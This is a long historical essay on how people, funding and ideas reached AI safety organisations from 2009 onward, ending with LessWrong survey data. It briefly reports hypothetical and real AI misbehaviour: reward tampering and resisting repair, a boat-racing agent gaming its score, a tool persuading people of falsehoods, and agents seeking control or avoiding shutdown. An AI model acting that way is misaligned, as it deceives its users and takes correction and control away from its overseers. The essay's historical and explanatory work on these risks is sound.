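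Finally, he rejected the argument that the Institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny. He noted that the Institute's leaders rejected this argument too.

### The replies

Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, accepted much of the criticism of the organisation. He agreed that its staff had often overestimated their own rationality, and said this was one reason to help launch CFAR. But he denied that success was a good test of rationality, arguing that psychologists' measures of it predict success only weakly. Karnofsky answered that among people as privileged as the Institute's supporters, rationality should predict success strongly. They disagreed partly because they meant different things by rationality. The psychologists' tests measure errors on set problems, whereas Karnofsky meant good judgment in running a life or an organisation.

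Muehlhauser agreed that the danger of a "Friendly" superintelligence was a terribly hard problem and might be impossible to solve. The Institute claimed only that research would reduce the risk.

Yudkowsky answered the proposal about tools by arguing that a program that recommends plans for curing cancer can't check every possible plan, and that people may not understand the one it selects. If its designers tell it to choose plans that people will find convincing, it may learn to convince them of falsehoods. If they tell it to make accurate predictions, it may choose predictions that come true because people believe them. One reader had imagined a program that told a patient death was certain, and the patient then gave up and died. Yudkowsky concluded that designing a safe tool would require much the same experts as designing a safe agent. He added that many well-known AI researchers had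 proposed different obvious solutions to the problem, but none had proposed Karnofsky's.

Muehlhauser argued more simply that agents are more useful than tools, so even if the first six teams build only tools, the seventh may build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument. He thought a team reckless enough to build an agent would also ignore the Institute's safety theory, so the remedy was to stop such teams. Yudkowsky had shown that tools could be dangerous, but not that they were as dangerous as agents. Karnofsky replied that there might be safer approaches nobody had thought of yet.

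In response to the objection that the scenario was too specific, Muehlhauser said that the case for concern didn't depend on a sudden jump. It assumed only that machines would eventually do most intellectual work and might not do what we want, and that research could help. The Institute wanted experts who could judge which research would stay relevant. Karnofsky accepted that his criticism had less force against this broader mission, but he said that it also required a more impressive organisation, and he still did not recommend the Institute.

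### What changed by 2016

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked on AI. In 2012 he had assumed that any topic this important must have experts, and that they ignored the Institute because they had strong counterarguments. The people he met told him their colleagues were mostly uninterested, or afraid of looking unserious. In June 2014, after a few months of investigation, he wrote that his best guess was that researchers were neglecting a real problem.

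Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it made the Institute's old arguments more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, but it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, agreed that getting machines to share human values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and saw none that used his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 convinced him that there were no strong counterarguments.

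Progress in AI had also weakened his own argument. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives rewards and learns to get more of them, so this method may produce an agent more easily than a tool. Deep learning systems were also hard to inspect, whereas he had expected a tool to show its reasoning.

By then Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of a GiveWell project and drew most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2015 it co-funded the Future of Life Institute's first grants for AI safety research. In May 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority. He judged causes by how important they were, how neglected they were, and whether money could help. His main doubt about AI had been whether money could help, but he had now heard of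 technical problems that researchers could start on. For example, a system that learns to maximise its reward might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then resist anyone who tried to repair it.

He did not adopt all of the Institute's views. He expected AI to do more good than harm, worried about misuse as well as accidents, and thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely. Open Philanthropy nevertheless became FHI's most important funder, giving it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI had hired Daniel Dewey, already a research associate of the Singularity Institute, as a safety researcher in 2012. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) describes the AI programme he was by then running for Open Philanthropy.

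### Argument, acquaintance or progress in AI

Karnofsky changed his mind mostly because of how researchers responded to the arguments for the danger of AI. New arguments had little to do with it, since he thought *Superintelligence* repeated ones he had already rejected. He had predicted that experts would have a good answer, but they did not. This was reasonable evidence against his old view, but weaker evidence for the Institute's, because researchers who have never thought about a problem will probably answer it badly whether or not it is real. Some also gave the simple reply that the danger was too remote. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared working on evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

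Karnofsky had come to see advanced AI as less remote. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He wrote that without this estimate, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but a lower priority. Progress in AI therefore best explains the size of Open Philanthropy's commitment.

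Both of Karnofsky's conclusions depended on people he knew. He based the forecast partly on long discussions with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He admitted that they were not a representative sample and that he could not document most of the conversations. He also shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at FHI before joining Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was living with Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

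Karnofsky considered his changing social circle a relatively minor factor. Friendship can't be the whole explanation, because he had known Vassar and Shulman since 2007 and had publicly rejected their conclusions twice. But friends told him what AI researchers thought and how fast the field was moving, and he became more willing to trust effective altruists' arguments as he came to respect the people making them. These relationships probably mattered more than he acknowledged, because they determined which evidence reached him.

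The psychology of judgment played almost no part in his explanation, although many of his rationalist contacts had used it to argue with him before he changed his mind. They told him that he was rejecting their ideas only because they sounded absurd. He had considered that possibility at length and concluded that he had better reasons, chiefly the thin evidence and the Institute's lack of achievements. In 2006, Yudkowsky had warned against using psychology in this way.

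## How people and ideas reached the AI safety organisations, 2009 to 2022

Karnofsky's change of mind brought a large funder to AI safety. By then, organisations in the field had been getting people, money and ideas for several years through rationalist reading and workshops, wealthy donors, FHI, effective altruism, and researchers who became worried more or less on their own. Each route needs separate evidence, because a founder can take an idea from Bostrom without hiring anybody from LessWrong, and a donor can fund a laboratory without sharing its founders' fears.

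### A Harry Potter novel and other reading

Many people first came across Yudkowsky's ideas in fiction. He published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in instalments from February 2010 to March 2015, in 122 chapters totalling more than 660,000 words. In his version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry grows up learning science at home. When he discovers magic, he tries to investigate it with experiments. The story also introduced Wason's 2-4-6 experiment to many readers who had never read a psychology journal. Harry gives Hermione the number puzzle on the train to school, and she makes the usual mistake of proposing only sets that fit her theory.

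Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* records that several of MIRI's larger donors first heard of the institute through the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. A fan wiki's entry on the novel quotes Scott Alexander's remark that a "surprising number" of people become rationalists or effective altruists through it. Alexander nevertheless refused to pay for copies for students in Bangalore, because a lot of people got angry the last time somebody spent charity money on printing fan fiction. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on behalf of effective altruists, had awarded $28,000 to give the book to winners of mathematical olympiads. According to a blog post quoted in Fanlore's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the reasoning was that talented students would read it and share it with their friends.

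None of these sources names a researcher whom the novel recruited. Nate Soares is a better documented case of someone who came to the field through reading, though much of what he read was textbooks. In 2013, while he was a software engineer at Google, he worked through MIRI's recommended reading list and posted reviews on LessWrong. He attended a MIRI workshop that December and joined the staff the following April. In 2014 Yudkowsky reportedly counted only four people in the world working full-time on making AI friendly: himself, Soares and Benja Fallenstein at MIRI, and Stuart Armstrong at FHI.

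### Workshops for future researchers

In December 2016, CFAR announced that it would concentrate on people working on existential risk, particularly from AI. It argued that AI safety needed better collective reasoning more than additional supporters. It therefore planned to teach AI researchers, effective altruists choosing careers, and people who wanted to understand how thinking works.

Some readers disliked the change. One, who doubted MIRI's views on AI, had attended a workshop that May partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI. Another feared that participants would feel pressure to agree that AI safety was important instead of working it out for themselves. CFAR only partly addressed the first reader's concern by continuing its general workshops, whose fees it still needed.

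CFAR and MIRI began running a summer programme together in 2015. The 2016 programme lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, from undergraduates to assistant professors. Participants started with a four-day CFAR retreat, took a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda, and then spent three days doing research together. The programme's last three days included forecasting practice in the style of Tetlock's tournaments. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) credited the previous year's programme with three hires, one full-time and two part-time. The programme still emphasised reasoning in 2019, when CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* listed "Doing rationality inside a human brain" first among the skills the programme was meant to improve.

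In 2018 the two organisations added AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of four-and-a-half-day workshops. MIRI paid all participants' expenses. About half of each workshop covered rationality and half covered AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI (2019) wrote that its hires and job trials "are typically drawn" from these workshops, and it had taken on six graduates by the end of 2019. Others went to FHI, OpenAI's alignment team and Ought, a small research nonprofit. In all, 12 graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR thought the workshops had helped cause nine of these moves.

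CFAR also counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, FHI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Of these, 38 had attended a workshop that CFAR ran alone or jointly, and CFAR believed that workshops had played a real part in the careers of at least 15 of them. The figure of 15 is the relevant one for recruitment, since people who already work in AI safety may attend a workshop to meet colleagues. CFAR made both counts itself, and admitted that neither it nor the participants could say with much confidence what would have happened without the workshops. It also said that MIRI had benefited far more than the other organisations.

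People who reached AI safety organisations by this route brought some of CFAR's vocabulary with them. Effective altruists provided some of the funding. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $2,652,500 over two years, partly for the summer programme and the workshops.

People also moved from the companies to MIRI. Evan Hubinger interned at OpenAI before joining MIRI in 2019, and later went to Anthropic. Jeremy Schlatter had helped build OpenAI's system for playing the video game *Dota 2*. MIRI's *September 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced that Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had become one of its advisers.

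### Thiel, Tallinn and DeepMind

DeepMind's founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can, at a time when few investors thought this was possible. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer, had met Shane Legg at University College London. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, had been a friend of Hassabis since his schooldays.

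In August 2010, Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Institute's annual Summit. It had taken him a year to get an invitation. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, calls the talk an "alibi", because Hassabis mainly wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. At a party in Thiel's San Francisco house, Hassabis started a conversation about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. DeepMind later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel and his firm.

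Yudkowsky's introduction helped DeepMind get its first major investment, but there is much less reason to think he gave the founders their ambition. In 1997 Hassabis was already telling people he would one day write a program to beat the best human Go player, and he had studied neuroscience to prepare for work on AI.

Legg had closer intellectual ties to the Institute. He had argued about safety with Yudkowsky's circle for years, and in a 2011 interview published on LessWrong he called AI his "number one risk for this century". So at least one founder was already worried about AI's dangers when he decided to build it.

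In 2009 Thiel told the Summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive. The New Atlantis reported that, on a panel with Yudkowsky at the same conference, Thiel said it was natural to get on board and "save the world" once he had heard about the singularity. Yudkowsky could use the same phrase, but he wanted the safety problem solved before anybody built a superintelligence, whereas Thiel wanted faster technological progress. The institute that organised the Summit feared a careless race to superintelligence, but a company trying to build superintelligence found its investor, Thiel, there.

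Concern about safety affected the terms on which Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any artificial general intelligence. Facebook offered the founders more money but rejected these conditions. Hodson reports that a contract gave control of any artificial general intelligence to an ethics board, on which all three founders sat.

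Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a clearer example of ideas leading to funding. He read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, arranged to meet him, and began donating to the Institute. People often list him with Thiel as one of DeepMind's original backers. A commenter, evidently Tallinn, corrected this under the LessWrong post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, saying that his fund had missed the first round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first investment round.

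### *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI

In 2009 Bostrom started writing a book about existential risks in general. Sandberg recalls that the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence*. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts, and Bostrom circulated an early version at a conference in January 2011 where Hassabis also spoke.

The book argues that a machine as good as people at designing AI could improve itself, perhaps very quickly. The first machine to do so might become too powerful for anyone to stop, and the future would then depend on its goals. Choosing those goals is difficult, because an instruction that sounds harmless can have disastrous results if a very capable machine follows it literally. Bostrom's best-known example, first published in 2003, is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. It turns everything within reach, including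 people, into paperclips or factories for making more, even though it has no hatred of people.

Elon Musk and Bill Gates both praised the book publicly. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject, as Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* records. In a blog post of February 2015, Altman repeated two of its main ideas. He wrote that a superhuman machine need not be evil to kill everybody, because it might not care about people, and the resources they live on could be useful for most goals. Ten months later, he and Musk launched OpenAI with several researchers.

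Bostrom's ideas had therefore reached OpenAI's founders, but it is less clear how much they contributed to the decision to found it. Musk had heard the argument before he could have read the book. Over lunch at SpaceX around 2012, he told Hassabis that he wanted to settle Mars so that people could escape disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work only if superintelligent machines didn't follow them there. Musk had never considered this, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

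The sale to Google ended that influence. Metz and colleagues report that in July 2015 Musk argued about AI with Google's co-founder Larry Page at a birthday party in Napa Valley. Page thought that digital minds should be free to compete with people, and called Musk a "specieist" for taking the human side. A few weeks later, Musk had dinner with Altman and a group of researchers to discuss a new laboratory. Altman had written to him in May that nobody could stop AI from being developed, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first.

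OpenAI's founders got their fear of an AI disaster at least partly from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but not their plan to start a competing lab, since both men thought competition would make a disaster more likely. Distrust of Google explains the plan better. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had interested many people in building AGI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, so the remark is weak evidence of how much Yudkowsky mattered, though it fits what Altman wrote in 2015.

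Many of OpenAI's first employees came from ordinary machine learning research. Ilya Sutskever, its research director, had worked with Geoffrey Hinton and another student on a famous 2012 image-recognition system. People like him would probably have worked on AI somewhere even if nobody had written *Superintelligence*.

### The people who left FHI

FHI also supplied staff to other organisations. Jan Leike worked at FHI before he moved to DeepMind, where he helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a system's answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Companies later used it to train nearly all the well-known chatbots. Around 2016, FHI's researchers began to publish regularly at AI conferences, partly because many people in the field doubted that AI safety involved any real science. Owain Evans and two younger researchers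 created a widely used test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods.

The institute did similar pioneering work on policy. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* announced that it had hired Miles Brundage to study AI strategy. The political scientist Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 and set up a team on AI governance, the study of how companies and states should manage the technology. It became the largest team at FHI. In 2018 Brundage and others published a report on malicious uses of AI, with contributors from OpenAI and several universities. The careers of FHI's former staff show how widely they spread:

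| Person | Work at FHI | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dewey | AI safety | Open Philanthropy's AI programme |
| Jan Leike | AI safety | DeepMind, OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Owain Evans | AI safety | His own research group in Berkeley |
| Miles Brundage | AI policy | OpenAI |
| Allan Dafoe | AI governance | DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | AI governance | OpenAI, then the British government's AI institute |

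FHI gave researchers such as Leike and Dafoe a salary and colleagues when very few other institutions would pay for the work. But not every move there shows that FHI recruited someone to the field. Leike had written a doctorate on theoretical AI before he arrived, and Dafoe was already a professor at Yale.

FHI's relations with Oxford's philosophy faculty, to which it belonged, eventually broke down. By 2019 FHI had about 40 staff, many of them not philosophers, and attracted more money than the faculty. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and work with companies, but the faculty's procedures were slower. Ough describes the faculty's irritation when FHI's staff ignored rules about email and travel, or forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest. FHI's staff once counted 308 emails needed to get access to a small grant that Oxford had already approved, and they named this amount of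 work "the Oxford".

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. Much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant remained unspent. The governance team left the university in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI, a separate nonprofit. That year Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran a programme for young researchers, resigned. In his letter he praised Bostrom's ideas but said that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research before the institute's relationship with Oxford. The faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

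Both published histories rely mainly on FHI's account, because the head of the faculty declined to speak to Ough and the university gave him only a general statement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, thought FHI had repeatedly damaged itself by refusing to cooperate. Whoever was more to blame, the freeze led many researchers to move to other organisations several years before the institute closed.

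### Effective altruism and the organisations of 2021

Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Anthropic all began in 2021. Their founders were connected to effective altruism in different ways.

Redwood has the most direct links to MIRI and effective altruism. Buck Shlegeris, one of its three founders, had worked at MIRI, where he was the contact for people interested in its computer science workshops. When the founders invited questions on the EA Forum in October 2021, they introduced Redwood as a "longtermist" organisation, using effective altruism's term for giving great moral weight to the long-term future. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, gave Redwood more than $9 million that year.

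Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, had taken part in MIRI's early workshops and written a paper with Yudkowsky and two others in 2013. He was then a graduate student in theoretical computer science, and wrote a blog called *Rational Altruist* about how to do the most good. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and left in January 2021. That April he announced ARC, a nonprofit that would study how to make AI systems try to do what people want. In 2022 Beth Barnes, who had worked with him on alignment at OpenAI, started a testing team at ARC that became METR the following year. The routes joined in her case, since her immediate tie to Christiano was as a colleague, but he had reached OpenAI through rationalist and altruist circles.

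Anthropic's history is more disputed. Metz and colleagues describe Dario Amodei as a researcher with ties to effective altruism who was unhappy about OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft. They report that he and others failed to persuade OpenAI's board to remove Altman, then left with about 15 people to build AI with the tight controls that effective altruists thought it should have.

Amodei gives a different account of why the group left OpenAI. In a 2023 interview with *Fortune*, he said that while making GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of ChatGPT, a group at the company had come to believe that models would keep improving as companies spent more computing power on them, but that this would not be enough to make them safe. He said the group's members trusted one another and wanted to work together on both improving models and making them safe. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that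 it was false to say they had left because of Microsoft, and that he thought it was more productive to pursue his own vision than to argue with somebody else's.

Anthropic's founders have also kept their distance from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, which she thought was rather outdated. But the movement is part of the company's history. Dario Amodei was an early signatory of Giving What We Can's pledge, and he and another founder, Chris Olah, were friends of Karnofsky's. Tallinn led the company's first investment round, of $124 million. The next, of $580 million in 2022, came mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was later convicted of fraud.

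The founders' accounts are probably right about what held the group together, because several of them had worked on the same models at OpenAI. Effective altruism mattered for the funding. Before ChatGPT made AI companies attractive to investors generally, a new company that talked a lot about catastrophe could raise hundreds of millions of dollars from people who already shared the concern.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

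Some influential work on safety seems at first to have come from ordinary machine learning. In June 2016, Amodei, Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They said little about superintelligence and discussed accidents that researchers could study with existing methods, using the example of a robot that cleans offices:

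1. It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
2. If it gets a reward for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes.
3. It can't ask its owner about every object, so it has to learn from limited supervision when to throw things away.
4. While experimenting with its mop, it might put a wet one into an electrical socket.
5. Habits that it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

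"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave machine learning researchers problems they could work on without accepting Bostrom's predictions, but the people who wrote it had ties to those who did accept them. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were the three friends whose views on AI progress had influenced Karnofsky. Christiano had support from the Future of Life Institute's grant programme, which Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. The acknowledgments thank Karnofsky, Beckstead, Dewey and Ord, as well as Jessica Taylor of MIRI. MIRI reported that, the same summer, people at an event it ran with FHI built a set of simulated environments for testing safety, partly inspired by conversations with Amodei, Olah, Christiano and Taylor. The paper is therefore good evidence that the ideas had reached machine learning in a new form, but it gives little reason to think they arose there independently.

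### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Stuart Russell has a better claim to independence. The first edition of his AI textbook with Peter Norvig, published in 1995, already ended by asking "What if we do succeed?" In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes a 2013 talk at a London art gallery in which he offered the audience five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: extinction, a cure for ageing, faster-than-light travel, a visit from superior aliens, and superintelligent AI. He chose the last, and compared the field's attitude to answering an email from the aliens with an automatic out-of-office reply from humanity.

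In the same year Russell gave the main lecture at a conference that FHI hosted in Oxford. The published accounts don't establish how much he learned from FHI and how much he had already worked out, but he had been asking the question before either FHI or MIRI existed. In 2016 he opened the event run by MIRI and FHI with a talk on reorienting AI towards "provably beneficial systems", and founded a centre at Berkeley with more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy. He was therefore already concerned when he gained money and colleagues from effective altruism.

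Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, knew the arguments long before he became alarmed. A 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom describes the two men talking at the Royal Society. At the time, Hinton expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

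Hinton's technical reason was that thousands of copies of the same neural network can each study different data and then share everything they learned by combining the changes to their internal numbers, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words. He had spent decades trying to make computers more like brains, and concluded in 2023 that computers might already have the better way of learning. Recent chatbots had also impressed him, including one from Google that could explain why a joke was funny.

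Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for computer science with Hinton and Yann LeCun, also changed his mind that year. He had attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in 2015 and later read Russell's book, so he knew the case for concern. By his own account, he had resisted it emotionally, because nobody likes to think that their life's work could be harmful. ChatGPT convinced him that machines could master human language much sooner than he had expected, and he began to worry about the world his young grandson would grow up in.

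Hinton and Bengio therefore both attribute the change to progress in AI. Earlier writers still mattered, because their argument was already there for the two men to return to once the technology improved. But neither man had to join LessWrong or effective altruism to take it seriously. When Bengio started a safety nonprofit called LawZero in 2025, its first donors included Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, all from the older network.

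### Calibrated probabilities

The organisations also took in ideas with very different origins. One idea from research on judgment was that people should state numerical probabilities and check how well calibrated they are. Rationalists had done this for years. In 2016 CFAR summed up its work on AI risk with the slogan "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", which refers to the Brier score used by Tetlock's forecasters.

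Readers pointed out that a lower Brier score is better, so nobody should want to boost it. A more interesting objection was that the score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose that something happens after four people have predicted it with different degrees of confidence. The alternative is a logarithmic score, which is $-\ln p$ for somebody who gave the event a probability of $p$:

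| Forecast | Squared error, $(1-p)^2$ | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | 1.00 | 13.8 |

When an event happens, having lowered its forecast probability from 50% to 40% adds much more to the squared error than having lowered it from 1% to one in a million. Yet a forecast of one in a million is a far worse mistake than a forecast of 1%. The logarithmic score, which Yudkowsky had recommended in an early essay, reflects this. The difference matters to people who study rare disasters, although neither score can help with a forecast of extinction, since nobody would be left to calculate it.

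Funders have come closest to using the method as psychologists do. Open Philanthropy's staff attach probabilities to predictions about their grants, and the results it published in 2022 showed that they were reasonably well calibrated. The AI companies have been more interested in the calibration of their models. Anthropic researchers reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models could often estimate the chance that their own answers were right. That same year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans taught a model to express such estimates in words.

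These experiments resemble the old ones on overconfidence, but engineers had their own reasons to run them. Machine learning researchers regularly test whether a classifier's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Companies have relied less on probabilities to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. The first safety policies Anthropic and OpenAI published, in 2023, were based mainly on thresholds for dangerous abilities.

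### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go together with almost any final goal. It is not based on research on judgment. Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and Armstrong, his colleague at FHI, defended it at greater length the next year. Yudkowsky had already reached a similar conclusion when he gave up his belief that a superintelligence would automatically do what is right.

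A simple model of an agent shows why the thesis is plausible. The agent considers each action $a$, estimates the probability of each outcome $o$, and chooses the action with the highest expected value:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o).$$

$U$ measures how much the agent values each outcome. Better predictions and a wider search for actions make the agent more capable, but they work equally well whether $U$ counts healthy people or paperclips. Bostrom combined this with a second thesis, that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off, because these help with almost any goal.

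Some philosophers reply that a truly intelligent being would recognise moral truths and act on them. In 2022, Vincent Müller, who had worked at FHI, and Michael Cannon made a subtler objection, arguing that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that can outwit people at everything should also be able to reflect on its goals, but the orthogonality thesis is about an intelligence that only finds means to fixed ends. A defender can answer that the machine might understand the objection to its goal and still have no reason to care. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely a company's training methods are to produce a dangerous one.

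Small systems had provided examples of the problem by 2016. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it steered the boat in circles there, crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race but scored about 20% more than human players. The designers had rewarded hitting targets when they wanted the boat to finish the race, and the program's skill at earning points did not correct that mistake.

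The thesis reached more of the people who mattered to AI safety than the practice of scoring forecasts did. Altman used it in his 2015 post, Russell discussed it in *Human Compatible*, and Hinton began warning in 2023 that machines would seek control as a means to other goals. The thesis was also much easier to adopt. Someone can accept it after an evening reading Bostrom's book, but finding out whether their 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time takes many forecasts and several years of scoring them.

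## What surveys show about recruitment, 2009 to 2026

Individual careers show that people reached AI safety by several routes, but not how many took each one. Surveys could provide those numbers, but most sampled LessWrong's readers, effective altruists, or people a funder already knew, rather than people in AI safety generally. A few sampled AI researchers, mostly to ask about topics other than recruitment. The results are still useful if readers keep track of who answered which question.

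### How readers found LessWrong

Scott Alexander ran the early surveys on LessWrong itself, where anybody who noticed the post could take part. He got 166 replies in 2009 and 1,090 in 2011. The results for four later surveys include how people had found the site:

| How people found LessWrong | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Harry Potter novel | 22.1% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 21.9% |
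| A link on another blog or site | 23.5% | 22.8% | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| A friend | 12.4% | 14.7% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| There since Overcoming Bias | 22.4% | 17.4% | 14.0% | 7.7% |
| Number of people in the survey | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 | 279 |

(The 2024 percentages leave out people who skipped the question, and the earlier ones include them. For 2024, the row for links combines Alexander's own blogs, at 17.3%, with all other blogs.)

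In the 2013 survey, 400 of the 1,636 respondents had come to LessWrong through Yudkowsky's novel. This is the basis for the common statement that a quarter of LessWrong's users found it that way, although the figure covers only those who took the survey. The survey also found that 912 respondents had read all of the novel published by then. Many of them must have found LessWrong first, so counting the novel's readers would greatly exaggerate how many people it recruited.

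The novel was still the most common single answer in the survey for 2024, almost ten years after Yudkowsky finished it. Of the 42 people classed as having joined within the past year, eight had come through the novel and nine through Alexander's blogs. But only 26 people said they had been in the community for a year or less, so the group of 42 may include some who left that question blank.

The share who came through the novel hardly changed in twelve years, but the later samples are small. The survey had 3,083 respondents in 2016 and 61 in 2020. According to *2022 Survey Results*, 186 people took part that year, 172 of them in the first week. The 2024 respondents were not a random sample of readers, and even if they had been, the true share for the novel could have been anywhere from about 17% to 27%.

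Alexander himself doubted that the surveys covered the whole community. In *2012 Survey Results*, he wrote that several people closely involved in the community had not heard of the survey until he mentioned it. One friend used the chat channel rather than the main site, and another mostly went to meetups. He estimated that about 400 of the 2012 respondents had been around in 2011 but had not taken that year's survey. The surveys would have been especially likely to miss people who found the ideas on LessWrong and then left to work on them.

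### Readers who became researchers

A survey of LessWrong's readers can show what proportion of them work on AI, but the claim about a pipeline concerns the proportion of AI safety researchers who came from LessWrong. The two proportions can be very different. For example, if a hypothetical field had 200 researchers and 120 of them were among the site's 20,000 readers, 60% of researchers would be readers, but only 0.6% of readers would be researchers.

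The surveys show that few readers worked on AI in the early years. In the 2012 survey, 39 people (3.3%) gave AI as their profession, as did 47 (2.9%) in the 2013 survey. *2014 Survey Results* lists 42 (2.8%), compared with 477 in practical computing jobs such as programming. The AI category included people with no interest in safety, so the share working on safety must have been smaller.

Ten years later, 15.4% of respondents gave AI as their profession, about five times the share in 2014. They numbered 41, one fewer than in 2014, and their share rose because far fewer other readers took the survey. The percentage alone doesn't show whether LessWrong had become a site for people who work on AI or whether those people were more willing than others to fill in the form.

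Most early readers did not share Yudkowsky's main worry. In 2012, Alexander asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The most common answer was an engineered pandemic, chosen by 23%, while 13.5% chose unfriendly AI. In 2014, 16.2% chose AI, still fewer than chose an engineered pandemic. Some of the readers surveyed also had little exposure to the site's ideas. The median respondent that year spent five minutes a day on LessWrong, and 7.1% had never heard of the Sequences.

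LessWrong could still have been an important source of researchers. AI safety was a tiny field, so the site could have supplied a large part of its staff even if nearly all of the site's readers went into other careers. Finding out whether it did requires surveying the staff.

The 2024 survey came closer to measuring recruitment, with a question on whether people had ever got a job or found an employee through the LessWrong community. Of the 268 who answered, 22 had done so once and 12 repeatedly, or 12.7% in total. Another 17 weren't sure or thought the community had been one of several factors. The question covered every kind of work and both sides of the hiring, so some of these jobs may have had nothing to do with AI safety.

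### First hearing of effective altruism

Surveys of effective altruists have asked more carefully how people got involved. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* acknowledges that it used a convenience sample, recruited in places where the organisers knew how to find people. Respondents had most often first heard of the movement through LessWrong, friends or Giving What We Can. LessWrong's high position is hard to interpret because an organiser would naturally look for effective altruists there.

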